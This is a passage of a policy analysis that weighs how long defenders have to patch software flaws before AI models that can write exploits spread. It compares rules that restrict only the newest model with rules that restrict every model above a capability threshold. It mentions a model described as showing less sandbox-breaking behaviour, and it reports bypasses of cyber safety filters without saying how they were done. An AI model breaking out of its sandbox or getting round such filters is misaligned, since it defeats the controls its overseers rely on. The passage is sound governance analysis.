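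With working filters, defenders on an ordinary schedule had 77 days, until 25 August, to find a flaw in time. If Astra's filters had failed at launch, those defenders would have had 27 days. In both cases, operators of industrial equipment on a slow schedule had no protected window.

GPT-5.6 Sol may not belong in the table. It was roughly level with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and Irregular's multi-stage test, and somewhat behind Mythos 5 on Irregular's test. Astra clearly belongs because it solved AISI's Zero Energy range, which Mythos 5 didn't.

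Filters rarely fail completely or on the first day. Each day Astra's filters held extended the window by a day, up to the 50 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. No published evidence shows that attackers have obtained Mythos-level exploit development from a filtered model. In OpenAI's tests of disguised or manipulative requests, Astra itself refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Sol's protection depended more on its separate filters.

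The result also depends on what counts as failure. If any bypass counts, Fable 5's filters held for three days at most and defenders had no window. But if a bypass counts only when it unlocks something older models can't do, the one in the Amazon report was not a failure. Anthropic has proposed that the industry rate bypasses partly on this basis, with a low score for capability gain when weaker models can already do the same thing. The second definition is better for estimating the window, because a bypass that gives attackers nothing new doesn't reduce the time defenders have.

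Other assumptions could lengthen the window. Partners had been using Mythos Preview, a slightly weaker model, since 7 April. Counting from then adds 63 days, making the ordinary window 140 days and even the slow one 19. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind Mythos 5 in exploit development, which AISI didn't test, the window for difficult exploits was still open in December.

The June suspension shortened defenders' head start. US partners lost access to Mythos 5 for about two weeks, and foreign partners for longer, although the order didn't cover Mythos Preview. The calculation also assumes that defenders find the flaws attackers would find. Different models find different flaws, so attackers with a comparable model would probably find some that defenders had missed.

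The largest error may come from the patching times. Most of the open-source flaws in Anthropic's count had no fix by November, and if a flaw is never fixed, its window is negative no matter how long the restriction lasts.

### The newest model or every model above a line?

A newest-model rule restricts a developer's most capable model until a better one replaces it, while a threshold rule restricts every model above a fixed level of ability, whatever its age.

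Suppose regulators had set a threshold in April at Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench. By the end of September, the threshold rule would have covered Mythos 5 and 5.1, Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and probably GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule restricting only the newest models would have covered just Mythos 5.1 and Astra. The other models would have been available without limits, even though they were no less dangerous than Mythos Preview had been in April.

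| | Newest model only | Every model above a fixed line |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the limit | The release of a more capable model | A test result |
| What ends it | The next release | A decision to move the line |
| What attackers can still use | The previous model | Models below the line, and any from developers who ignore it |
| What it requires | A list of each developer's models | Agreed tests, retesting, and cooperation between developers |

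Restricting only the newest model is easy to do, but the benefit depends on how much better that model is than the last. The rule withholds almost nothing if the improvement is small, and it withholds a large improvement only until the next release. With releases two months apart, the restriction could end before an ordinary patch, which takes 59 days, has reached most users.

Developers already base some restrictions on capability thresholds and others on order of release. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold, it isolated its test environments, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and added monitoring for risky actions. Daybreak's access rules largely follow the order of release. Anthropic has kept cyber filters on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 even though neither belonged to its most capable line at launch. It also stores all traffic from Mythos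 5, Fable 5 and any later model of similar or greater ability for 30 days to help it spot misuse.

A threshold needs a test that is accurate near the line, so a weak model must not be able to pass by reproducing published answers. The test can still work if every later model gets full marks. The rule must also specify a token budget and tools, because a model can do much more with a larger budget. An older model that was below the line at release might cross it a year later with better tools, so it would need retesting. IAPS wants the US government to do more of this testing itself, since most evaluations rely on what developers report.

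The rule also needs a way to lift restrictions, because cheaper models soon cross any fixed capability threshold. OpenAI rated the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol Critical eleven weeks after releasing Astra. Eventually the limits would cover nearly every useful model. Regulators could raise the threshold once software makers had patched most of the flaws that models at that level can find, but patching is the slowest part of the process.

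Restricting more models also means more refusals for legitimate users. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests, and the update after the Amazon report blocked more. Better filters can reduce these refusals. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

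The table of protected windows allows a rough estimate of what a threshold could add. If every closed developer had withheld models at Mythos 5's level entirely, the ordinary window would have been 77 days without relying on anyone's filters. A failure of Astra's filters could have shortened that window by 50 days, so the rule would have guarded against losing up to 50 days, or 106 if GPT-5.6 Sol counts as comparable. But ordinary customers would have had to do without Fable 5 and Astra for work unrelated to hacking. A threshold rule that allows release with filters would let customers use those models but give no protection if the filters failed.

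Neither rule would have extended the window past 23 October unless it also applied to Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Current plans for government testing have a similar gap. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier", so officials can test the models and their safeguards before release. A model that only catches up with the frontier wouldn't qualify, even if it were the first model at that level that anyone could use without restrictions. Testing such models would require a fixed capability threshold, and developers would have to submit open-weight models before release because they can't withdraw the weights once published.
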